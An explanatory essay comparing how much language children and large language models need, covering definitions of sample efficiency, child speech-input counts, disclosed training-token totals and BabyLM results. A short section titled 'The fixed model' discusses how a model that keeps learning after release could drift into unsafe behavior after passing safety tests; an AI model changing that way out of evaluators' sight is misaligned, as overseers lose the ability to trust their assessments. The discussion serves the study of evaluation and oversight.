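# Human and machine sample efficiency, and what it means for AI oversight

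## What sample efficiency measures

Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. The term comes from machine learning, where many papers call it "data efficiency", but researchers also apply it to people, such as a toddler picking up words or a teenager learning to drive. Much of the interest in it comes from comparing children with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting text. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that these models take in roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. The implications of that estimate depend on choices that people who quote it seldom explain.

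The full quantity is n(e, T, P), the smallest number of samples a learner with prior P needs to reduce its error on task T to e. The prior is whatever the learner knows or assumes before the first counted sample. Error can be the share of wrong answers on a test or, for a language model, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Because a learner can get lucky or unlucky examples, theorists usually require it to reach e with high probability, say 95%. The formula doesn't include computation, so a very sample-efficient learner can still need a lot of it.

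Changing e, T or P changes n, often by orders of magnitude. The value of n also depends on what counts as a sample.

### What counts as a sample

A language model learns in four ways. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that training changes. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that led to a reward. In-context learning happens within a single session, when the model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights.

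The natural unit of a sample depends on the kind of learning. For pretraining it is the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. For fine-tuning and in-context learning it is usually the example. For reinforcement learning it can be either the task or the attempt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a common training method has the model produce hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might work a textbook problem once or twice. A model that makes a thousand attempts at each of a thousand problems has therefore had a thousand samples if we count tasks, or a million if we count attempts.

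Studies of people tend to count words or hours. Words can be converted to tokens at the usual rate, which makes 100 million words about 133 million tokens. The rate varies with the text, but even an error of a factor of two is small compared with a ten-thousandfold gap.

Hours are a less straightforward measure. Atari 100k, a standard test in which programs learn old video games, allows 100,000 steps of play. Each step covers four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of real-time play, according to the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.

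Bits seem the obvious common unit, but they cause the most trouble. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects published estimates of how much information people take in and put out. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages. Zheng and Meister put total sensory input near a billion bits per second and total behavioral output near 10, though others contest the output figure. An hour of listening to someone talk therefore comes to about 140,000 bits counting only the speech, or 3.6 trillion counting everything that reaches the senses. The second number is about 25 million times the first, a difference more than large enough to erase or reverse any gap between people and language models. Much of the sensory stream is redundant, and nobody has a settled way to discount it.

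A different solution is to count only the learner's actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores people and AI systems on how many actions they need to win small puzzle games that they have never seen and that come without instructions. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. The score cleanly compares how much of the game each learner must see, but it leaves out the thinking between moves, which for a machine could amount to the equivalent of years.

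### Fresh data and repeated data

A learner can also see the same sample more than once. Developers call one full pass through the training data an epoch. A model that makes R passes through U unique tokens trains on D = R × U tokens. Four epochs over one billion unique tokens therefore give a sample count of four billion if repeats are counted, or one billion if they are not.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a price on the repeats. They trained small models of several sizes on the same data for up to 16 epochs, and for each repeated run they found the amount of fresh data, U_eq, that gives the same loss in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is then

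η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

which is 1 if a repeat does as much good as a fresh token and 0 if it does none. For a second pass η came out between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell with every further pass, reaching one half after four or five epochs for models trained on few tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those trained on many. Past a certain point more passes made the models worse. So one or two repeats nearly count as new data, and a fiftieth repeat does not.

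Whether repeats should count toward the total depends on the purpose of the count. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that those 40 million games would still matter even if AlphaZero were shown to need only 100 games against a real simulator and could have imagined the rest. The 100 is the useful number for an engineer with little data and plenty of computing power. But Byrnes argues that it is misleading for a comparison with people, because people pay little attention to their senses while replaying a memory or a chess game in their heads, so the replay takes the place of new input. His argument seems right for that comparison, and reporting both U and D lets readers choose which count to use.

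### Learning from scratch and learning one more thing

The prior affects n more than any choice of unit does. A program with the solution written into it needs no samples, so its perfect score is not evidence that it can learn. A learner with no assumptions cannot learn at all, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, made priors central to his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he describes intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and argues that a test of it must control for priors, experience and the difficulty of the generalization. Otherwise developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposes stating the priors openly and keeping them close to those that people seem to be born with: notions of objects, agents with goals, small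 numbers and simple geometry.

Sample efficiency can mean how much data a learner needs from scratch, or how much it needs to learn one more skill once it has an education. Comparing a teenager's few dozen hours of driving practice with the training data of a self-driving car mixes the two, because the teenager's figure measures the second and the car's mostly measures the first. The teenager has also had some sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching traffic, which should either be counted as data or treated as part of the teenager's prior.

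For machines, researchers can measure how much data pretraining saves. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models pretrained on text and calculated how much more of the new data a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this extra amount the "effective data transferred". To take invented numbers, if a pretrained model reaches a given loss after 1,000 examples and an untrained one reaches it after 50,000, pretraining has supplied the equivalent of 49,000 examples and multiplied the effective size of the fine-tuning set by 50. The multiplier is large when the pretraining data resemble the new task. When they don't, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) concludes, performance depends much more on collecting new examples.

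How much data a model needs depends heavily on the task, even when the model and its prior stay the same. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using 50 to 5,000 examples per task. Some tasks needed a few dozen examples to reach human-level accuracy, while others needed thousands. On some tasks, accuracy barely changed until the number of examples passed a certain point, then rose sharply. The model's performance before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how much data it would need.

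This helps with a dispute about how efficiently models learn after pretraining. Patel grants, for the sake of argument, that the trillions of tokens in pretraining might stand in for what evolution gave people. He objects that this cannot explain why AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grade answers for each further skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without so much teaching. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* emphasizes that a good model shown one example of an unfamiliar notation will often use it correctly. Both observations can be true, because Patel is describing skills that training must build into the weights, while the essay describes patterns that a model can pick up from its prompt.

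### Two learning curves

The remaining factor is the target error. Suppose two learners face the same task and their samples are counted the same way. After n samples, learner A's error is e = 1/√n and learner B's is e = 0.56/n^(1/4). To reach a given error e, A needs 1/e² samples and B needs about 0.1/e⁴.

| Target error | Samples A needs | Samples B needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
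| 5% | 400 | 16,000 | 40 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 625,000 | 250 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

A can be ten times or a thousand times more sample-efficient than B, depending on the target error. For targets above about 32% error, B needs fewer samples than A. One could also compare their errors after the same number of samples. After 10,000 samples, A's error is 1% and B's is 5.6%, which sounds like a modest difference even though it describes the same two curves.

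The curves are invented, but their steepness is realistic. The loss of a language model trained on D tokens roughly follows a formula called a scaling law, L = E + B/D^β, where E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text and B and β are constants fitted to the data. If β is 0.3, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about ten times the data, and no amount of data brings the loss down to the floor. Small changes in the target therefore have a large effect on n.

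Real learners seem to have curves of different shapes. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The model's key exponent equals 1 if each new bit of language counts for as much as the last, and exceeds 1 if later experience counts for more. It was between 10.6 and 13.3 for the children, but stayed near 1 for GPT-2, an early and small language model that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. If the result holds, the ratio between the child's and the machine's sample efficiency grows with the size of the vocabulary to be learned. However, the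 result rests on a statistical fit, and children's brains mature as their vocabularies grow, so the curve reflects maturation as well as improvements in learning from experience.

The same thing happens between machines. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), models of different sizes did about equally well on facts that appear often in the training text, but larger models did better on rare facts. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much more a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when given extra computing. They estimated that their best recipe needed 5.17 times less data than the standard one when pretraining on 200 million tokens. When they trained an existing model further on mathematics, a related recipe reduced the data needed 17.5-fold.

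Je and Raffel avoid choosing a target by averaging a task's performance over all data budgets up to 5,000 examples. Their measure depends on the largest budget and on whether the budgets are spaced evenly or, as in their experiments, logarithmically. A sample count also doesn't show how a learner's behavior changed during learning. La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues found that four children began by favoring "a" while a small language model began by using only "the", though both ended up using the two about equally (*Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*).

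### The fixed model

The amount of data a model needs to learn one more skill also affects how long a safety test stays valid. Most tests examine a model whose weights are fixed for release. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluators test the same model that users will get, so their findings hold until the next version. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that this approach assumes one snapshot represents the system every user meets. The assumption has been fair for most AI systems, which *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes as static after deployment. It is weaker for a model that keeps learning in use, because the model could drift into unsafe behavior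 after passing its tests, a risk that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises. How fast the assumption weakens depends in part on n. A test from release day may describe a model for months if the model needs a million examples to pick up a new habit, but it could be out of date within hours if the model needs only five.

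## Counting the language data of people and of models

In 2023, Frank estimated the ratio of the text in a model's training set to the language a child has heard. A developer knows how much text it used, even if it doesn't publish the figure. The amount a child has heard is always an estimate, because nobody has recorded a whole childhood. Researchers record some hours or days and scale up, which introduces much of the error.

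### Recording what children hear

Many recent counts come from a small recorder that a child wears all day in the front pocket of specially made clothing. Software called LENA (Language Environment Analysis) sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, the child's own voice, other children, television and noise. It estimates the number of adult words from the pattern of consonants and vowels, without identifying the words. One large set of these recordings covers 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area, with children between two months and four years old. Adults spoke about 12,700 words near the average child in a 12-hour day, or 4.6 million a year, and the figure hardly changed with age after early infancy.

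The software counts only clear adult speech, typically from within about ten feet of the child. It leaves out overlapping speech and other children's speech, and it counts a parent's phone call the same way as a bedtime story. In 70 hours of recordings that people also transcribed, its word counts were just 2% too low on average, though later checks found that LENA overestimates some measures and that its accuracy depends on the setting. A single day is also a noisy sample. When 52 of the Denver families recorded two days in a row, the average fell from about 13,600 words the first day to 12,000 the second.

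Transcripts show what people actually said, but they take so much work that researchers can only transcribe samples. Betty Hart and Todd Risley, whose 1990s study is still the most famous in the field, had observers visit 42 American homes for one hour a month. Transcribing and coding the tapes took another four years. They concluded that by age four, children in poor families had heard 30 million fewer words than children in professional families. But they scaled each hour up to a 14-hour day, even though the visits were typically in the early evening, when families talk a lot. Their poorest group had six children. The Denver recordings put the gap between the most and least educated families at about 4 million words by age four. A gap of 30 million appeared only between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%. The Denver figure seems the better guide to typical differences,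 since it comes from whole-day recordings in many more homes.

A newer approach is to record nearly everything. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, put cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day through each child's first 1,000 days. They have analyzed the recordings of eight children, who each had between 6 and 27 million words spoken near them over 495 to 990 days. With this much data, researchers have little need to extrapolate from hours to months. The remaining errors come from automatic transcription of distant, noisy speech and from missing what the child heard away from home, such as at daycare, in shops or at a grandparent's house.

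### From days to lifetimes

Frank estimates bounds instead of an average. His "soft" ceiling is about a million words a month from the people around the child, and his floor is about 100,000. At these rates, a child hears between 6 million and 60 million words by age five. At the ceiling rate, a person hears 200 million words or a little more by age 20. Reading two or three 100,000-word books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year, so a literate 20-year-old could reach 400 million. A 20-year-old at the floor who doesn't read would have heard about 30 million.

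The Denver average, about 390,000 words a month, is well within these bounds. But the child with 27 million words in the recordings by Raviv and colleagues heard at least 830,000 words a month at home, and may well have heard more than a million once speech elsewhere is added. Across 13 studies of English-speaking homes, average counts ranged from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. Over a 12-hour day, the higher rate gives about 12 million words a year, which matches Frank's upper bound. That bound therefore describes a talkative household, and some children will exceed it.

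The most commonly quoted figure is 100 million words by about age 13. It comes from BabyLM, a yearly contest in which researchers train language models on a child-sized amount of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from the Denver recordings, multiplied it by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million, and rounded up. The figure is therefore generous for speech. It assumes that the rate for American children under four holds until adolescence, and it makes no separate allowance for reading. At the Denver average, a 13-year-old would have heard about 60 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) still describes up to 100 million words as a "human-sized" amount of data.

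For adults, a common figure is 350 million words by college age. Levy and colleagues (2012) needed a number for a study of how people read unusual sentences, and supposed that the average student had met "no more than 350 million words". A footnote backs this up with three extrapolations:

- Recordings of one American child between 9 and 24 months old held under 10 million words in 4,260 hours. The footnote extends this to about 300 million over 20 years, which works only if the child hears speech at the recorded rate for more than 17 hours every day.
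- Hart and Risley estimated that a four-year-old in a professional family has heard 50 million words. Five times that is 250 million.
- University students speak about 16,000 words a day. If people hear three times as many as they speak, 20 years of listening comes to 350 million words, which the footnote gives as "about 300 million".

The last calculation assumes that a newborn socializes as much as a student, and its factor of three is a guess. None of the three calculations includes reading, which would raise the totals. Frank's ceiling and Levy's limit also rely partly on data from the same child, whom the MIT researcher Deb Roy recorded at home, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

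Such estimates tend to lose their qualifications when later papers cite them. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, cite 350 million words as what an average college-age person experiences, although Levy and colleagues offered the figure as a limit. They also describe their own training set of 150 million tokens as a little less than half of that amount, but 150 million tokens is about 115 million words, which is a third. These errors are small next to a many-thousandfold gap, but they matter to anyone who wants to train a model on a human amount of text and claim that the amounts match.

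### Children whom adults seldom address

Nearly all of these totals describe American families. Children in many rural societies hear less speech than city children, and much of it comes from other children. *Cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* cites an almost tenfold difference in the share of speech directed to children under three between Chicago and Yucatec Mayan communities in Mexico. Among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, people speak directly to young children for about half a minute an hour, by one estimate. At a brisk 150 words a minute, that would be 900 words in a 12-hour day and about 1.6 million by age five, roughly a quarter of Frank's lower bound.

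Researchers dispute how much of this difference is real and how much is due to definitions. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues, in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, analyzed day-long recordings of 24 Tsimane' children aged from 6 months to nearly 5 years. Their estimate of the children's input changed greatly when they included overlapping speech, background speech and non-linguistic vocalizations. A strict definition probably undercounts most in places where many people talk at once, and a count of adult words misses the speech of siblings, who do much of the talking in some homes.

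It also matters whether children learn from speech that isn't meant for them. Weisleder and Fernald (2013) studied 29 Spanish-learning toddlers from low-income families and found that speech directed to the child was associated with a larger vocabulary, but overheard speech was not. However, other researchers have shown in experiments that children can learn words by overhearing them. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) assembled the largest collection of recordings, with over 40,000 hours of audio from 1,001 children on six continents. Their study doesn't settle the question because it focused on how much the children themselves vocalized.

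Counting all audible speech seems right for a comparison with language models. A training set's token count includes the spam and boilerplate that got past the filters, whether or not the model learned anything from it, so the human count should include overheard speech, such as the neighbors' conversation or a parent's phone call. Counting only speech directed at the person makes the human total several times smaller and the gap larger by the same factor. Anyone who does this should discount the model's data in the same way. Warstadt and colleagues also include overheard speech in their figure of 100 million words, although they note that directed speech alone can vary tenfold or more across cultures and social groups.

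### What developers disclose

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on text from a collection of about 500 billion tokens. The training run processed 300 billion tokens, repeating some sources several times and using only part of others. DeepMind's Chinchilla followed in 2022 with 1.4 trillion tokens, which Frank rounds to one trillion. The experiments behind Chinchilla suggested that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, and training sets then grew quickly.

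Meta trained Llama 3.1 (July 2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) on 14.8 trillion. In April 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Two Chinese companies disclosed lower totals in early 2026. Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, and Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by taking an earlier model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and training it on about 15 trillion more. Disclosed training sets grew almost thirtyfold between Chinchilla and Llama 4 Scout.

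OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts for their leading models, so the only figures available are leaks and outside estimates. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4's training set in its 2023 report, citing competition and safety. Google does publish counts for its small open models, such as 14 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 3 (March 2025). In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

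The disclosed totals for models are exact, unlike the human ones, but they mix very different things. Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens cover 119 languages and dialects, a lot of code, and text that other models wrote. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion include images and video. A "word" of code or Chinese is only loosely comparable to an English word that a child hears. To compare languages, BabyLM's organizers adjust word counts for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content, but there is no such adjustment for code or images. Dutch needs about 5% more bytes than English and Chinese about 1% fewer, so differences between these languages are a minor source of error.

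Developers also seldom say how much of a training data total is repeated text. Counts of the language people hear have the same ambiguity, since a recorder counts the words of a child's favorite picture book again each time it is read aloud.

### The ratio

The table converts tokens to words at 1.3 tokens per word, so Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens become about 11.5 trillion words. The human totals are 6 million words for a five-year-old with low language input, 100 million for a 13-year-old (BabyLM's figure), and 400 million for a well-read 20-year-old.

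| Model | Training tokens | Times a low-input five-year-old | Times a 13-year-old | Times a well-read 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 38,000 | 2,300 | 580 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 180,000 | 10,800 | 2,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 1,900,000 | 114,000 | 28,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,900,000 | 115,000 | 29,000 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 28.5 trillion | 3,700,000 | 219,000 | 55,000 |
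| Qwen 3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 4,600,000 | 277,000 | 69,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | 5,100,000 | 308,000 | 77,000 |

The ratios range from 580 to 5.1 million. The choice of model changes the ratio by a factor of up to 133, and the choice of person by up to 67. Published figures differ because of the same two choices.

Frank estimates the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold. The low end comes from comparing GPT-3's dataset of 500 billion tokens with a literate adult's 400 million words, a ratio of 1,250. The high end comes from comparing the models of the time with a young child who hears little speech at home. Warstadt and colleagues compare a childhood total of less than 100 million words with the training data of models from the same period and get "3 or 4 orders of magnitude". Elsewhere in the paper, they write that models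 need hundreds of times more language than a person meets in a lifetime. The two figures are compatible because a lifetime holds several times as many words as a childhood, and some of the models were smaller.

Patel's estimate of "close to a million fold" uses newer models and a different person. He assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Training on 100 trillion tokens would make the ratio 500,000, and a ratio of one million would require 200 trillion. The largest disclosed training set, Llama 4 Scout's, gives a ratio of only 200,000. Patel also treats words and tokens as the same thing, which inflates the ratio by about 30%. His 500,000 is 400 times Frank's 1,250. The assumed growth in training data accounts for a factor of 200, and the choice of person for a factor of 2. "Close to a million" might be right for the leading closed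 models, but it depends on numbers that their developers haven't released.

Which column to use depends on the question. For general knowledge, the well-read adult is the fairest comparison, because current models answer questions about law and organic chemistry. The ratio in that column is between 28,000 and 77,000 for the disclosed models since 2024. For learning to speak, the younger ages make more sense, because five-year-olds already talk fluently. All the columns count only language, not the other things people see, hear and touch.

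Errors in the human counts can't close the gap. Llama 3.1's word count would be 1,000 times a 20-year-old's only if the 20-year-old had heard or read 11.5 billion words. That is almost 1.6 million words a day from birth, or more than 1,600 a minute for 16 waking hours a day, which is faster than anyone talks or reads.

More seriously, the table compares how much data each learner received, while sample efficiency is about how much it needed. Developers often train far past the point where extra data is the best use of their computing power. When Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it wrote that the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for its smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was about 200 billion tokens. Meta used 15 trillion because the model kept improving and small models are cheaper to run. At 200 billion tokens, the ratio of the model's data to a 13-year-old's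 would have been about 1,500 instead of 115,000, though the model would have been somewhat worse. People also get more data than they need. A child at Frank's lower bound hears a tenth as much language as one at his upper bound, and Frank points out that the child who hears less can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

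## What models learn from a child's amount of language

To find out how much language a model needs, researchers train models on only as much as a child gets and test what they learn. The best now come close to individual adults on a standard test of English grammar. They do much worse at telling correct questions from incorrect ones, and they pick up almost no general knowledge.

### The BabyLM challenge

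Much of this work comes from BabyLM, the yearly contest that is the source of the figure of 100 million words for a 13-year-old. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. They can choose their own text or use the organizers' collection. About 29% of that collection is transcribed conversation with children, and most of the rest is children's books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. Every model is then scored on the same tests, including some that the organizers hold back until shortly before the deadline.

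The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. Individual adults choose the correct sentence roughly 90% of the time, and their pooled answers reach 96%. Other tests cover everyday knowledge about objects and people, and reading comprehension, for which models are usually fine-tuned first.

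Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winners of the first round, in 2023, outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, some 15,000 times the Strict limit. The tests focused heavily on grammar and reading, though, so the result doesn't mean that the small models knew as much as Llama 2. The winning design, ELC-BERT, let each layer of the network draw on the output of every earlier layer, in proportions that the model learned during training.

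The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined two ways of training. A GPT-style model reads from left to right and predicts each next word. A BERT-style model is given a whole passage with some words hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides. Models tend to learn more grammar from a small text by filling gaps, but a model trained only that way isn't suited to writing. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, who built GPT-BERT, made the two methods compatible by having the network predict each hidden word from the position just before it, as a GPT-style model does. One network can therefore be trained on both tasks with the same text. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), GPT-BERT scored 81.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after training on 100 million.

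These scores overstate what a model could learn from a child's experience. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children. A third came from educational web pages and another third from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages generated by a much larger language model. The word limit included those passages but not the trillions of words used to train the model that generated them. The first two rounds also let developers train their models on the same text as many times as they liked, and in 2024 the entries that used more computing generally scored higher.

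The organizers therefore capped rereading in 2025. A model could read at most 1 billion words in total in the Strict track, or ten passes through 100 million, and at most 100 million in Strict-Small. The organizers also retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules as a baseline. No entry beat it in the Strict track, where its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests, against 58.4 for the winning entry and 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3 and the best baseline 57.3. With rereading capped, the amount of computing was only weakly related to the scores in either track.

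The 2026 round kept these limits and added a track in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. The organizers also cleaned their text collection because researchers had found more toxic and hateful sentences in it than in the training text of larger models such as BERT.

### Which changes helped

Over the first three rounds, the best results came from changes to the network's architecture or to its training objective, the task it is trained to do. The winner of the 2025 Strict track learned to restore passages with varying shares of their words hidden. The Strict-Small winner mostly hid the words it was worst at predicting, so less of its training went to easy ones. Both started from the GPT-BERT design. Simpler changes, such as cleaning the text or choosing better training settings, also helped.

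Ordering the text from simple to hard did little to improve learning, even though it was the most popular approach in 2025. The idea is that models might learn faster if they start with simple sentences, as children do. Entrants ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth, but none of these orders gave consistent gains. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that using the model's own predictions to choose the next training text works better. This may be because a sentence that looks simple to a person can be hard or uninformative for a model.

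Training on pictures hasn't helped so far. In 2024 and 2025, no entry trained on images and captions beat the organizers' baselines. The organizers had computed the image data in advance with another network, which may have held the entries back.

A more promising idea is to give models feedback, as parents do with children. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model make up stories, which Llama 3.1 8B scored for readability, coherence and creativity, and used the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. A model that had read 90 million words and then received this feedback got higher scores for its stories than one that had read 500 million words without feedback. They conclude that 1 million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of reading.

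The details make that comparison less striking. The whole corpus held 90 million words, so the 410 million extra words were rereadings of text the student had already seen. The student also practiced by writing 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens each, or as many as 33 million tokens in total. The teacher that trained the student also graded it. The feedback barely changed most other skills, although the share of correct answers about where objects ended up in a story rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. For 2026, Choshen and colleagues merged the interaction and image tracks into the main ones, partly because no interactive entry had beaten the best models that learned from text alone.

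Some abilities hardly appear at this scale under any method. Entries in 2024 and 2025 scored close to chance on tests of everyday knowledge. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. The organizers hoped to replace fine-tuning with a few examples in the prompt, but found that the models couldn't reliably learn that way. Earlier research suggests that the internal circuits for such in-context learning form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the Strict limit allows about 1.3 billion, counting repeated passes over the same text.

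### Grammar from ten million words

Bazin and colleagues compared the BabyLM winners with other models trained on small amounts of text. They conclude that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words.

| Model | BLiMP score, 10 million words | BLiMP score, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa (BERT-style) | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 80% | 85% |
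| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 81% | 86% |

Measured from the 50% that guessing earns, GPT-BERT made about 86% of its total gain in the first 10 million words, and GPT-2 made 64%. Ten million words is less than many children hear by age three. Model design also matters more here than the amount of text, since GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words scores higher than GPT-2 trained on 100 million.

Some skills take longer to level off. One of the 2025 tests asked models for the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veed". According to Charpentier and colleagues, scores didn't change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. A test that mixes easy and hard constructions can hide such delays, because the easy ones produce most of the early gain.

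Models trained on a child's amount of language are particularly weak at forming questions. To turn "The boy who can swim is tired" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front, giving "Is the boy who can swim tired?" A learner who instead moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Can the boy who swim is tired?" Most of the questions that children hear fit both rules, yet children learn the right one. Noam Chomsky and others have long argued from such cases that children must be born with knowledge that restricts which grammars they consider. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of conversation with children and tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. One network followed the correct rule 26% of the time and the other 15%, so both favored the wrong rule.

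More text of the same kind doesn't seem to fix this. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 on the constructions that feature most often in this debate. It scored 65% after training on 10 million words of partly child-directed text and 69% after 50 million, but it stayed barely above chance on question formation. On some other constructions, its scores fell with more text.

Text from children's lives has no consistent advantage over other text either. GPT-2 scored 61% on BLiMP after 4.3 million words, whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. On Yang and colleagues' test, however, 10 million words of child-oriented text led to a score of 65%, compared with 49% for Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take the mixed results as a sign that models and children compute differently, because a faithful model of a child should benefit from the language children hear.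 This inference seems reasonable but weak, because speech to children is repetitive and often refers to things in view, and a model trained only on transcripts gets the repetition but lacks the visual context.

The scores also don't settle whether grammar is inborn. Bazin and colleagues reject the claim that language models have refuted inborn grammar, since the models that master these constructions were trained on far more language than any child hears. But the failure of a few small networks doesn't prove that inborn grammar is necessary. Some researchers also doubt the tests, because people can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version beside it. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) find in *Bigger Is Not Always Better* that a model can learn robust linguistic generalizations from a human amount of text, but not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns.

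### Recordings of real children

The BabyLM collection mixes many sources that no single child would encounter. *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of his waking hours over that period and contains roughly a quarter of a million spoken words, which the researchers paired with 600,000 still frames.

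Their model turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less similar when they don't. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the boy's recordings, one of which showed the object. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. The model trained on the boy's recordings fell to 34.7% when tested with photographs of unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds.

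The experiment shows that a learner can connect some common nouns with objects using a small part of one child's experience and no inborn knowledge of language. However, the main test covered only 22 kinds of object. The model also received written transcripts, so it didn't have to work out where each word begins and ends, which infants must do by ear.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) compared the language of different homes, using transcripts of headcam recordings from 20 English-speaking families. They trained separate models on each family's speech, on mixtures, and on everything together. Each family contributed between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million. A young child hears that total in at most about five months, so the models had much less language than the study's title might suggest.

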